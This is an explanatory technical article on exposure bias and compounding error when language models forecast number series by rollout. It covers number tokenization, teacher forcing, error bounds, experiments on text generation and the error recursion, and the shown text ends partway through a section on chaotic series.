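# Exposure bias and compounding error when language models predict numbers

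## How a language model predicts a series of numbers

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the histories a sequence model is trained on and those it is given in use. It affects autoregressive models, which produce a sequence one piece at a time, each based on the pieces before it. Those earlier pieces come from real data during training but from the model itself in use. When an autoregressive model forecasts a series of numbers, such as hourly electricity demand, an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later prediction and may cause further errors. This growth in total error is called compounding error. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are autoregressive, and researchers have used them as forecasters since the early 2020s by writing the series out as text.

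### Tokens, training and rollout

A language model works on tokens. These are the units into which a fixed program, the tokenizer, cuts text: a word, part of a word, a digit, a comma. The model gives any string of tokens u₁, …, uₙ a probability, one token at a time:

p(u₁, …, uₙ) = p(u₁) × p(u₂ | u₁) × … × p(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁)

The probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of each token given all the tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any distribution, so splitting a series into tokens introduces no error. But the network's estimates of these probabilities can be wrong.

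Training fits those factors to a large body of text. At every position, the network receives the true preceding tokens, and training raises the probability of the true next one. Ronald Williams and David Zipser named this practice teacher forcing in 1989. Even if the network predicts the fifth token incorrectly, it receives the correct one before predicting the sixth, as though a teacher had corrected it.

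When the tokens describe the future, the true values are not yet known, so the model forecasts by rollout. It outputs probabilities for the next token, a sampling routine picks a token and appends it to the input, and the model runs again. According to *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022), a rollout takes its contexts from the model's own output, whereas teacher forcing takes them from the data, and the two sets of contexts may diverge as the text gets longer. "Exposure bias", a term from research on text generation, refers to that difference.

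### Numbers as text, and back again

The best-known method for forecasting with an unmodified language model is LLMTime, which Gruver, Finzi and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) and applied to GPT-3 and LLaMA-2. LLMTime first rescales the data, because large values waste tokens. Each value x becomes (x − b)/a, where b is at or somewhat below the smallest value in the history and a is a chosen percentile of the shifted values. LLMTime uses a percentile instead of the maximum so that some of the rescaled history exceeds 1 and takes an extra digit. The prompt then contains examples of numbers getting longer, and the model can write values larger than any in the history.

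LLMTime then writes every number with the same number of decimals, which makes the decimal point redundant, so it drops the point. With two decimals, 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 and 123.0 become 12, 123, 1230 and 12300. Commas separate the time steps.

Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. GPT-3's tokenizer split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit could change the split. Gruver and colleagues put spaces between the digits to force one token each. This helped GPT-3 but hurt LLaMA-2, whose tokenizer already separated digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that these models do arithmetic much better when the groups of three start from the right-hand end of a number, as they do with thousands separators. Both designs are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations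 for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the families with single-digit tokens, and newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight models among those with three-digit tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts for two Claude models from September 2026 that are consistent with groups of three digits counted from the left.

The way a tokenizer splits numbers changes the length of the rollout. Counting commas, a forecast of 96 three-digit values takes about 384 tokens if every digit is its own token and about 192 if each value is one token. Single-digit tokens also give the model more chances to get a digit wrong within a number, and a wrong leading digit causes a far larger error than a wrong final one. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) use Llama-3 models, which have three-digit tokens, to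 continue the solutions of physical equations. They map every value to an integer from 150 to 850, so that each value is exactly one token. The rounding sets a floor that the error cannot reliably go below.

*LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) leaves values in their original units instead of rescaling them, on the hypothesis that the scale of a problem gives the model useful information about it. In the paper's own tests, however, accuracy fell as the range of values widened and when negative numbers were included, because the model then had more characters to get right.

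LLMTime draws about 20 complete continuations, splits each at the commas, restores the decimal point and undoes the rescaling. The forecast for each time step is the median of the sampled values at that step, and their spread indicates the uncertainty. When the model generates a value, its input includes the earlier values from the same continuation but never the medians.

Converting the model's text back to numbers can fail. In *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), fewer than half of the untuned language model's forecasts could be read as numbers, and most of the failures were strings of digits that did not end. The strongest general models rarely have this problem. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a simulated series and its driving variables as text tables and asked for a list of timestamps and values, 128 to 864 steps long. With up to ten attempts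 allowed, no model left more than 16 of the 37,665 tasks without a usable forecast. These two models also forecast best. At their highest reasoning setting, they reduced the error by 72.5% and 70.0% relative to repeating the last value, compared with 64.5% for the best purpose-built forecaster. At that setting they took several minutes per series, while most of the purpose-built models took under half a second. Because the two models reason at length before they answer, their forecasts may depend on more than continuing a string of digits, so conclusions about LLMTime do not necessarily apply to them.

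### One series, two steps

Suppose a museum counts 600, 650, 700 and 750 visitors on four successive Sundays, and the next two counts will be 800 and 850. (The series and the model's answers are invented.) Dividing each count by 1,000 and keeping only the first two decimal digits gives the prompt 60,65,70,75 followed by a comma.

The model makes its first prediction from a history of true values. It writes the digit 8 and then, with the 8 now in its input, the digit 3. The result is 83, or 830 visitors, which is 30 too many. Under teacher forcing, the true value of 80 replaces the 83, and the model makes its second prediction from 60,65,70,75,80. In a rollout, the 83 stays, and the model predicts from 60,65,70,75,83. The table shows one possible prediction from the true history and three from the history containing the error.

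| History before the second prediction | Model writes | Distance from the actual 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,65,70,75,80 (true) | 86 | 1 |
| 60,65,70,75,83 (self-generated) | 88, adding the usual 5 | 3 |
| 60,65,70,75,83 (self-generated) | 91, repeating the latest jump of 8 | 6 |
| 60,65,70,75,83 (self-generated) | 85, treating 83 as a blip | 0 |

So a mistake may persist, grow or disappear. All three answers to the false history are reasonable, and the right one depends on whether 83 is a count or a guess, which cannot be determined from the text. *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho, 2026) constructs a small artificial system with this property. In that system, the correct next value after the same two recent values is −1 if they come from the data and +1 if they arise during a rollout, so a predictor that receives only the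 numbers cannot get both cases right.

### Why error grows with the horizon

The horizon is the number of future steps to predict, and forecasts usually get worse as it lengthens. Some of the added error comes from randomness in the series itself, so no change to training or decoding can remove it. If each Sunday's count equals the previous one plus 50 plus an independent random shock with standard deviation σ, even a perfect forecaster has a typical error of σ at one step and σ√h at h steps, because the h shocks add up. The typical error is therefore twice as large at four steps as at one, and five times as large at 25.

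The model's one-step predictions are also imperfect, even from true histories. Suppose the number of visitors grows by 50 each week, but the model always adds 40. Given the true history, each prediction is 10 too low. In a rollout, the model adds 40 to its own last prediction, so it is 10 too low after one week, 20 after two and 200 after twenty. The error accumulates even though the model behaves exactly as it did in training. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2025) makes a related division of multi-step error into irreducible noise, structural bias and the variance that comes from estimating a model. According to its analysis, feeding predictions back can amplify the variance but can also reduce the bias, depending on the data and on how nonlinear the problem is.

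Exposure bias is a further effect, in which the model predicts less accurately from histories it wrote itself. For example, a model might reliably add 5 while the series is regular, but lose the pattern and write 91 after it makes an irregular step. Training showed the model few histories like this, so it didn't learn to continue them correctly. Compounding error is a broader term that also covers the model that steadily adds 40.

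Feedback is not harmful in itself. Requeima and colleagues compared predictions that condition on the preceding values with predictions that treat each value separately, and the conditioned predictions were better in every ordering of the targets they tried. This is weaker evidence for the point than it looks, because much of it consists of log-likelihoods, which by the chain rule score each value given the true earlier values, as in teacher forcing.

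### Telling the causes apart

A plot of average error against horizon cannot distinguish these effects. Random shocks alone make the error grow with the square root of the horizon, and the model that adds 40 makes it grow in a straight line. Exposure bias might make the curve bend upwards, but so might an ordinary one-step error in a series whose own dynamics enlarge small differences.

It helps to compare a model's predictions for the same step from the true history and from its own self-generated history. The first prediction shows the ordinary one-step error, and a much larger error in the second shows that something is compounding. Subtracting one error from the other overstates the model's contribution, however, because the true history includes recent shocks that were unforeseeable during the rollout, and a deviation already in the history carries forward even if the model makes no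 further errors. A fairer test compares each prediction with the best possible prediction from the same history. If the museum's rule makes 88 the best continuation of a history ending in 83, a prediction of 88 has no error and a prediction of 91 has an error of 3, even though the actual value is 85.

Arora and colleagues define a measure of this kind for text. They posit an oracle, a reference distribution o that stands for the truth, and score the model p at each step by the expected value of log(o/p) when the next token comes from the oracle. A perfect model scores zero, so the randomness of the data itself drops out. Let ε be the average score per token on contexts from the oracle, and R the total score over l tokens on contexts from the model's own rollout. The excess error is then

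(R − lε) / lε × 100%.

The measure is zero when the model does equally well on both kinds of context. *DistillLens* (2026) applies it to student models, using the teacher model they imitate as the oracle.

For numerical series, it is hard to find an oracle that gives the correct continuation of any history. A simulation provides one because an experimenter can apply its rule to any history. Real visitor counts do not, because nobody could observe what would have followed a Sunday with 830 visitors if that Sunday never happened. On real data, a gap between teacher-forced and rollout error is therefore evidence of compounding error in general. It is evidence of exposure bias only after the analyst has accounted for shocks and carried-over deviations.

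Good scores on true histories do not guarantee good forecasts. Green and colleagues prove that two predictors can agree on essentially every history in the data and still produce different forecasts once the rollout moves outside the range of those histories. In their experiments with small neural forecasters (not language models), a simple classifier could generally distinguish self-generated histories from real ones more easily as the rollout went on. The effect was strong on one standard benchmark series and weak on weather data.

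### Language models without digits

Some forecasting models contain a language model but don't generate their forecasts as text. *Large Language Models for Time Series* (Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a survey, separates prompting, where the series enters as text, from designs that use the language model as a backbone between numerical layers. GPT4TS, for instance, splits the series into patches, which are blocks of consecutive values. A trained input layer turns each patch into a vector, and a pretrained GPT-2 processes the vectors. Time-LLM does something similar with LLaMA-7B.

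Whether a backbone model can have exposure bias depends on how it produces its output. In GPT4TS and Time-LLM, a final linear layer outputs the entire horizon in one pass, so the model never takes its own predictions as input and there is no rollout. *Closing the Loop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these models with AutoTimes, which also builds on a language model but generates its forecast autoregressively, and so takes its own predictions as input, as LLMTime does.

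Some researchers group Chronos with AutoTimes, but *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes it separately because its forecasting ability comes from training on large collections of time series, not on text. Chronos sorts values into bins and assigns each bin a token. Its rollout samples these tokens one after another, and each token represents a whole value.

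## Exposure bias in theory and in text generation

Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy an expert. The model learns from recordings to predict the action the expert took in each situation. Dean Pomerleau applied the method to autonomous driving in 1988. Its weakness is that a small error can put the model in a situation it has hardly seen. A good driver, for example, rarely drifts towards the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from it.

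Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave a general analysis of this weakness. Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. The assumption fails here because the model's actions determine which situations it encounters next. Ross and Bagnell showed that errors can therefore compound, and gave an upper bound on the total error that grows with the square of the task's length.

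Researchers working on text identified the problem separately. Williams and Zipser had described teacher forcing for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues argued that early mistakes accumulate when a model trained this way generates text. They proposed scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own predictions into the training histories. In 2016 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues called the mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

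### Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning

Arora and colleagues made the link between the two fields exact by treating the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the process that produced the training text as the expert. Taking an action appends the token to the text. Behaviour cloning minimises the model's average loss over the situations the expert reached. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action, behaviour cloning has the same objective as teacher forcing.

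In the museum example, the situation is the list of counts so far, and the expert is the turnstile. A forecaster has one disadvantage compared with a driving model, which is that it gets no new data after the last true value, while a car's camera keeps showing the real road whatever the model just did.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task has T steps and each situation has one correct action. Let εₜ be the probability that the model acts wrongly at step t after a true history, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the T steps. The aim is to bound the expected number of wrong steps in a rollout.

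Until its first mistake, the model has done exactly what the expert would have done, so its history matches the expert's. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.

After that mistake the history is no longer true, and the values εₜ give no information about the model's accuracy. The proof has to allow for the worst case, in which every step from t to T is wrong. That makes T − t + 1 wrong steps. Multiplying the probability of each case by its cost and adding up gives

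expected wrong steps ≤ Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ εₜ = T²ε.

One factor of T counts the steps where the first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps it can affect. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the total would be Tε. When εₜ is the same at every step, the middle expression equals εT(T + 1)/2, so T²ε is about twice as large as necessary.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, a model whose errors do not spread gets 1 step wrong on average. If the model instead never recovers from a mistake, and the risk of a first mistake is 1% at every step, the probability that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over the 100 steps gives about 37 wrong steps on average. The bound T²ε gives 100, which is uninformative because there are only 100 steps.

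Most models presumably fall between these cases. The table gives calculated values for a model that, after a mistake, has a fixed chance of recovering at each step.

| Chance of recovery at each step | Wrong steps in 100 | Wrong steps in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no recovery) | 37 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 (errors do not spread) | 1 | 2 |

Doubling the sequence length triples the number of wrong steps if the model cannot recover from a mistake, but only roughly doubles it if the model has a 10% chance of recovery. The quadratic growth depends on mistakes being permanent, or nearly so. A steady chance of recovery makes the growth linear once the sequence is long enough.

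No proof can improve on the quadratic rate without a further assumption. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell with an example that produces this rate with only three states. Interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the expert labels situations the model itself reaches, have a linear guarantee when a single wrong action can do only limited damage.

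The bound also counts mistakes regardless of their size. If the true value is 85, forecasts of 86 and 860 each have a loss of 1, although numerical error has no upper limit. And a real series seldom has one correct next value, so a theory of forecasting has to compare probabilities.

### What the chain rule guarantees

The chain rule makes that comparison possible. Let P be the true distribution over sequences of T tokens, and Q the distribution from which the model samples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over sequences drawn from P, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. Both P and Q are products of per-token probabilities. The logarithm of their ratio is therefore a sum over tokens, and so is the divergence:

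KL(P‖Q) = Σ E[ KL( P(·|hₜ) ‖ Q(·|hₜ) ) ],

where t runs from 1 to T and hₜ is a true history of t − 1 tokens. Every history on the right comes from the data, as in teacher forcing. But Q on the left is the distribution over whole sequences that a rollout produces. Reducing the error on true histories therefore also brings the distribution of rollouts closer to the truth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, use this identity to question whether teacher forcing is a biased objective at all.

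By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most √(KL/2), so a small divergence limits drift. If the per-step divergence on true histories averages ε over T tokens, the limit is √(Tε/2). Suppose the event is that visitor numbers pass 900 at some point in the next 100 tokens. With ε = 0.0001, the probability of this event in the model's rollouts must be within about 7 percentage points of the true one. With ε = 0.01, the margin is 71 points, which is too wide to guarantee much. Keeping the same margin over twice as many tokens requires halving ε.

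This is compatible with the quadratic bound. The chain rule limits the probability that a rollout goes wrong, but a rollout that does go wrong can still have errors at up to T steps.

The guarantee covers only tokens sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and changing the temperature, which makes sampling more or less random, both produce different distributions. The guarantee also depends on ε for the particular series. When LLMTime applies GPT-3 to a series, GPT-3 has not been trained specifically to make ε small for that series. An analyst cannot measure ε from real data, because the model's average log loss on true histories is the sum of ε and the randomness of the series itself, and only the sum is observable.

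### Exposure bias as a failure to generalise

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, extends the chain-rule argument. Maximising the likelihood of the data with an autoregressive model means training on true histories, so there is no reason to train on generated ones if likelihood is the only goal. A network with enough capacity could match its training distribution under teacher forcing. Schmidt therefore sees what people call exposure bias as a failure to generalise, judged by some measure other than likelihood that they usually leave unstated.

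Likelihood on a finite test set doesn't fully capture what makes text good. Two models can get identical test scores even if one gives some of its probability to fluent sentences that happen not to be in the test set and the other gives the same amount to gibberish. A reader would prefer the first model. Schmidt regards the proposed cures for exposure bias as forms of regularisation, meaning changes to training that help a model on cases outside its training data.

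Forecasters usually state the measure they use besides log loss, such as the average squared error over the horizon. That answers part of Schmidt's complaint, but they cannot tell from the log loss on true histories which of two models will do better by that measure.

Schmidt also argues that exposure bias matters less in tasks such as translation, where the source text stays in the model's input as it generates the output. Forecasting is an intermediate case. The true history also stays in the input, but the most recent values are the model's own predictions, and in many series recent values matter most.

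Arora and colleagues object that Schmidt offers neither a formal analysis of exposure bias nor direct evidence linking it to generalisation. The objection is fair, but the chain-rule argument does not depend on such evidence, because it concerns what teacher forcing would achieve with a perfect fit. Learning theory and experiments must determine how close real training comes to that.

### Learning from a limited number of sequences

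The bounds above take the per-step error on true histories as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how error depends on length when a model learns from n recorded sequences. They assume that the truth is among a finite set Π of candidate models, and that training selects the candidate with the lowest log loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected model satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

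where D is the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Here it compares the model's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences. The length T does not appear in the formula. Longer sequences increase the guaranteed error only if they require a larger set of candidates.

If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the model's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R × D², where R is the largest total reward a sequence can earn. If a sequence earns one point for being right as a whole, R is 1 and the bound has no factor of sequence length. If each step can earn a point, R equals the number of steps, T, and for a given D the bound grows in proportion to T, not T².

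The proof of the quadratic bound is still valid, but the bound is loose because the proof adds up εₜ as if each step brought a separate risk of leaving the true path. With an average error of 1% per step over 100 steps, 63% of sequences contain a mistake if the risk is independent at every step, but only 1% do if the model gets 1% of sequences entirely wrong and the rest entirely right. In the second case, a rollout has at most 1 wrong step on average, even with no recovery.

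Foster and colleagues therefore work with the probability that the model and the expert disagree anywhere in a sequence. Up to their first disagreement, both have the same history, so this probability is the same whether the model or the expert generates the sequence. An upper bound on this probability that holds on true histories therefore also holds on the model's rollouts.

Whether the result applies to language models and forecasts depends partly on how the set of candidates, Π, grows with T. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, applies the same parameters at every step, so Π need not grow with T. With separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to T, and the rate is again quadratic in T.

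The random case matters more, because most text and most series are random. With a random expert and one point per step, the worst-case shortfall is of order T√(log |Π|/n), so n, the number of training sequences, must grow with T² to keep the total shortfall fixed. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this growth in general, even one that can query the expert during training. The average shortfall per step still does not depend on T.

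Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The robot's shortfall hardly changed with length, and the game player's shrank slightly. For a language task, they trained a small GPT-2 network to complete strings of three types of bracket, then trained an identical network on its output. Here the copy's shortfall increased with the length of the string. They attribute the increase to the task, since longer strings need a more complex model, and a rough measure of the first network's complexity did rise with length. That explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the copy's accuracy on true and self-generated histories, so the experiment cannot exclude an effect of feedback.

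### When no candidate model is right

A network is unlikely to match the process behind a real series exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examine this case, which statisticians call misspecification, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compare the model that training selects with the best model available, measuring each model's error as its squared Hellinger distance from the truth over whole sequences. Under teacher forcing, the ratio of the selected model's error to the best model's error can grow in proportion to sequence length, even with unlimited data.

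An example with two candidate models shows how. The structure is theirs, but the figures here are chosen for outputs of 100 tokens. Prompts come in three kinds: common, occasional (6.9% of the total) and rare (0.1%). The correct output is a hundred a's for common and occasional prompts, and a hundred b's for rare ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Picks a or b at random throughout on rare prompts | Gets the first token wrong one time in five on occasional prompts |
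| Share of sequences containing a mistake | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Average log loss per sequence | 0.069 | 0.015 |

Model A is a much better generator than model B, but training favors model B. Model A incurs a loss of log 2 on each of the 100 tokens for a rare prompt, while model B incurs a loss of log(5/4) on just one token for an occasional prompt. Log loss is summed over tokens, so a rare failure that lasts for the whole sequence can add more loss than a much more common failure that affects a single token. With longer sequences, training can favor a model whose single-token failures are even more common.

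In this example no mistake causes another, since Model B errs on its first token and then continues correctly. Its rollouts are worse than they need to be by a factor that grows with length, but not because the model conditions on its own output. Rohatgi and colleagues use "error amplification" and "exposure bias" for the general phenomenon, but the example shows that a decline with length does not by itself establish exposure bias in the narrower sense of worse predictions from self-generated histories.

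Changing the loss helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that adds up per-step losses, the ratio grows at least in proportion to T on some problems. The proof uses models with separate parameters for each step and a best candidate whose error is only 2 to the power −T, so it describes an extreme case. An estimator that compares candidates on whole sequences keeps the ratio constant, but it is impractical for large models. For one simple class of models, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant ratio, though growth slower than T remains possible. For the same class with two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues show that learning the sequence in chunks of K tokens reduces the ratio to about T/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

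The result also depends on how one measures misfit. Foster and colleagues obtain a guarantee that does not depend on length if the best candidate is close to the truth in χ² divergence. This measure heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something that happens. Model A scores very badly on it, because it gives the correct output on rare prompts a probability of 2^−100, and model B is the better choice. In practice, it matters to a forecaster whether the model gives some probability to every course the series might take.

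### Experiments that switch the history

Experiments on text have reached conflicting conclusions about the size of the effect. He et al. reasoned that if self-generated histories do harm, replacing them with true ones should improve what the model writes next. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it a 20-word opening, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the real article or the model itself. They scored the model's next 20 words for quality and diversity. A build-up of errors should have given the true histories a clear advantage that grew with their length, but the ratio of the scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 at every length.

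Scores of this kind compare the output with reference texts and might miss subtle damage, so He and colleagues also built a case in which they knew the true probabilities. They treated a 16-layer network as the truth and trained a weaker 4-layer network on text generated by the larger one. The larger network could then supply the correct probabilities after any history. The smaller network's error on the next word was 0.1% to 2.7% higher after its own words than after true ones, depending on the measure and the length of the history, and did not trend upward with length. Shuffling the words of the true history raised the error by almost 90%. This shows that the test can detect a harmful history and suggests that the model's own output was not very harmful.

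Human raters also found little difference in quality. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave continuations of 60-word histories an average of 3.61 when the history was real text and 3.59 when the model had written it. Ratings for consistency with the history differed by about 3%, partly because the histories the model wrote were worse text to be consistent with.

The model could also recover from a shuffled history. Its next words were worse than usual, but the damage faded as it continued to write. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the work, suggests that this ability counteracts exposure bias. In the earlier table, the model would belong in one of the lower rows.

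He and colleagues also give a reason to expect a small effect. They construct a two-token model whose error is 1.8 times as high after its own first token as after a true one. To reach that ratio, the model has to generate one token far too often and predict badly after it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that combination, because a model most often generates sequences that were common in its training data, and those are the sequences it was trained most to continue. This argument concerns typical text, so it gives less reassurance about a numerical series that enters a range the training data never covered.

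A ratio near 1 also does not measure a model's overall quality. As He and colleagues note, a model that chose every word without regard to the history would pass their test.

### Experiments that add up the error

Arora and colleagues used a different design and reached the opposite conclusion. Their model was the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and their oracle was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on the same Wikipedia collection. They gave the model 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and let it generate text until the text ended or reached 512 tokens.

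Arora and colleagues report the excess error defined earlier and the accumulated error, R/ε, where R is the total loss up to a given length on self-generated histories and ε is the average per-token loss on the oracle's histories. If errors did not accumulate, R/ε would equal the length. They found that R/ε grew almost quadratically with length and the excess error rose almost linearly.

The excess depended on how they picked each token:

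| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.96% | 0.90 |
| Beam search (5 candidates) | 69.72% | 0.81 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39.37% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 24.75% | 0.16 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35.37% | 0.17 |
| Sampling from the top 94% of probability | 48.71% | 0.22 |

Beam search keeps several partial outputs and returns the most probable one. The repetition score for human text was 0.03. The paper gives an excess of 60.96% for greedy decoding in the table but more than 70% in a figure caption, without explaining the difference.

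The differences between rows must come from the histories that each decoding method creates, because the average loss on the oracle's histories does not depend on the method. Greedy decoding and beam search tended to fall into loops that repeated the same sentence. Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, correlated almost perfectly with the per-token loss on the oracle's histories (0.9997) but only weakly with the average loss in rollouts (0.40). Perplexity is calculated on true histories, so it does not measure how well the model continues from text it has generated itself.

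"Near-quadratic" describes the shape of the growth better than its size. At 512 tokens, the bound T²ε is 512 times the total without accumulation, while the measured excess of 25% to 70% makes the total only 1.25 to 1.7 times as large. The bound also doesn't strictly apply, because its proof limits the loss at each step to 1, and log(o/p), the loss that Arora and colleagues use, has no upper limit.

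The oracle is another weakness. It was also trained on real text, so its probabilities after a strange, looping passage are as untested as the model's, and some of the excess may be the oracle's error. The oracle had extra training on Wikipedia, so the measured loss combines the model's mistakes with its unfamiliarity with Wikipedia articles.

### Why the two results differ

Differences in length explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it. If the excess error with ordinary sampling (temperature 1) rose linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be only about 5% at 60 tokens, the longest history for which He and colleagues give full results. The 5% is for the accumulated total, and the excess for the sixtieth token alone would be about 9%. He and colleagues found smaller values after 60 words, 0.2% by one measure and 1.1% by the other, and very similar values in further tests with 80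 and 100 words.

The choice of measure may explain some of the remaining difference. He et al. use measures with an upper limit, so a disastrous prediction counts for little more than a bad one. When the loss has no upper limit, a few disastrous histories can dominate the average. Their smaller network was also trained directly on its oracle's text, whereas GPT-2 lacked the extra training its oracle had received.

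For forecasts, the better design depends on whether typical errors or rare large ones matter more. Switching histories shows whether a model's typical output harms its next prediction. Summing an unbounded loss gives more weight to rare rollouts that go badly wrong, and a single one of these can dominate the average squared error of a numerical forecast. Both experiments used models far smaller than those of 2026, so their percentages don't show how large the effect is in current systems. Running the history switch over 500 tokens or more, with both kinds of measure, would separate the effect of length from the effect of the metric.

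## How an error in one number changes the next

A forecast value can be wrong by a little or a lot, and its error may shrink, stay the same size, or grow when it carries over to the next prediction. By contrast, theories of text generation usually treat a token as either right or wrong, or compare probabilities.

### The error recursion

Suppose that the next value of a series depends only on the current one, so x(t+1) = g(x(t)), where g is the true rule. The model has learned an approximation, f. In a rollout it applies f to its own last forecast, x̂(t), which has the error Δ(t) = x̂(t) − x(t). The next error is

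Δ(t+1) = f(x̂(t)) − g(x(t)) = [f(x̂(t)) − f(x(t))] + [f(x(t)) − g(x(t))].

The first bracket is the effect of the old error on the model's output. For a small error it is about A·Δ(t), where A is the slope of f at x(t). The second bracket is the error the model would make from the true value, as under teacher forcing. Calling it ξ(t) gives

Δ(t+1) = A·Δ(t) + ξ(t).

Here A is the sensitivity of the next prediction to the current error, and ξ(t) is the fresh error, including any random shocks in the series. Zhang and colleagues state this recursion in *Closing the Loop* to motivate a method for correcting forecasts during generation.

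An error made j steps ago now counts A multiplied by itself j times. If the size of A never exceeds a, and no fresh error exceeds γ, a rollout that starts without error satisfies

|Δ(H)| ≤ γ(1 + a + a² + … + a^(H−1)) = γ(a^H − 1)/(a − 1)

after H steps. When a = 1 the limit is γH. The dynamics are contracting if a is below 1, and the error then levels off at no more than γ/(1 − a). They are expanding if errors grow from step to step, and the limit then rises geometrically.

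The table applies the recursion to a forecast of 96 hourly values, with a fresh error of 0.01 at each step. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) total error when each fresh error is equally likely to be positive or negative.

| A | After 12 steps | After 48 steps | After 96 steps | After 96 steps, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
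| 1.05 | 0.16 | 1.9 | 21 | 3.4 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first few steps. By step 96, the error with A = 1.05 is more than 200 times the error with A = 0.9, although the error when predicting one step from true values is the same.

An upper bound describes the case where every new error pushes in the same direction and every step amplifies error as strongly as the worst one, so it does not show that real rollouts diverge. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis is local and that not every rollout diverges. The linear approximation also fails once errors are large, and the output format may limit their size. Bao and colleagues, for instance, write every value as a three-digit integer, so no error can exceed 999 units.

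The museum example shows how loose the bound can be. One of the possible models repeats the latest jump, so each prediction is twice the last value minus the one before. After the mistaken 83, it wrote 91, 99 and 107 where the true values are 85, 90 and 95. Its errors, starting with the 83, are 3, 6, 9 and 12, growing by 3 at each step. Because this model uses two past values, A is a matrix, and it can multiply the size of an error by at most 2.41 in one step. Ten steps after the first mistake, the geometric bound allows an error of about 20,000, while the actual error is 33.

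### The sensitivity of the series and of the model

Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, write the model as the true rule plus an error function, f = g + ε. The slope of f, A, is then the slope of g, which belongs to the real system, plus the slope of ε, which belongs to the model. If the real system shrinks a disturbance to 0.9 of its size at each step and the slope of ε is 0.15, the model's A is 1.05, so the forecast amplifies disturbances that die out in the real series.

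This can still happen when error on true histories is low, because a small ε on those histories barely constrains its slope in directions the data never take. In the museum example, the true values in the prompt always rise by 5, so "add 5 to the last value" and "repeat the latest jump" give the same prediction from every true history. The two rules differ only after an error.

Cai and Lin tried to measure the propagated part of the error in a neural weather model (not a language model). They compared a rollout with a single-pass prediction of the same distant hour, and the rollout's error grew much faster. The gap is good evidence that feeding predictions back into the model increased the error, but it doesn't give the slope of ε, because the single-pass prediction uses a different mapping from present to future. The growth also wasn't geometric throughout. The rollout's mean absolute error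 for surface temperature rose from 0.60 at 6 hours to 2.14 at 96 hours, then more slowly to 2.61 at 168 hours.

### When the series itself amplifies errors

In a chaotic system the slope of the true rule is, on average, expanding. Even a perfect model then loses track, because nobody can measure the starting value exactly. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the subject, define the Lyapunov exponent λ as the long-run average rate at which the logarithm of a tiny error grows. An error then grows roughly as e^(λt), and a forecast stays within a given tolerance for about

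prediction time ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error).

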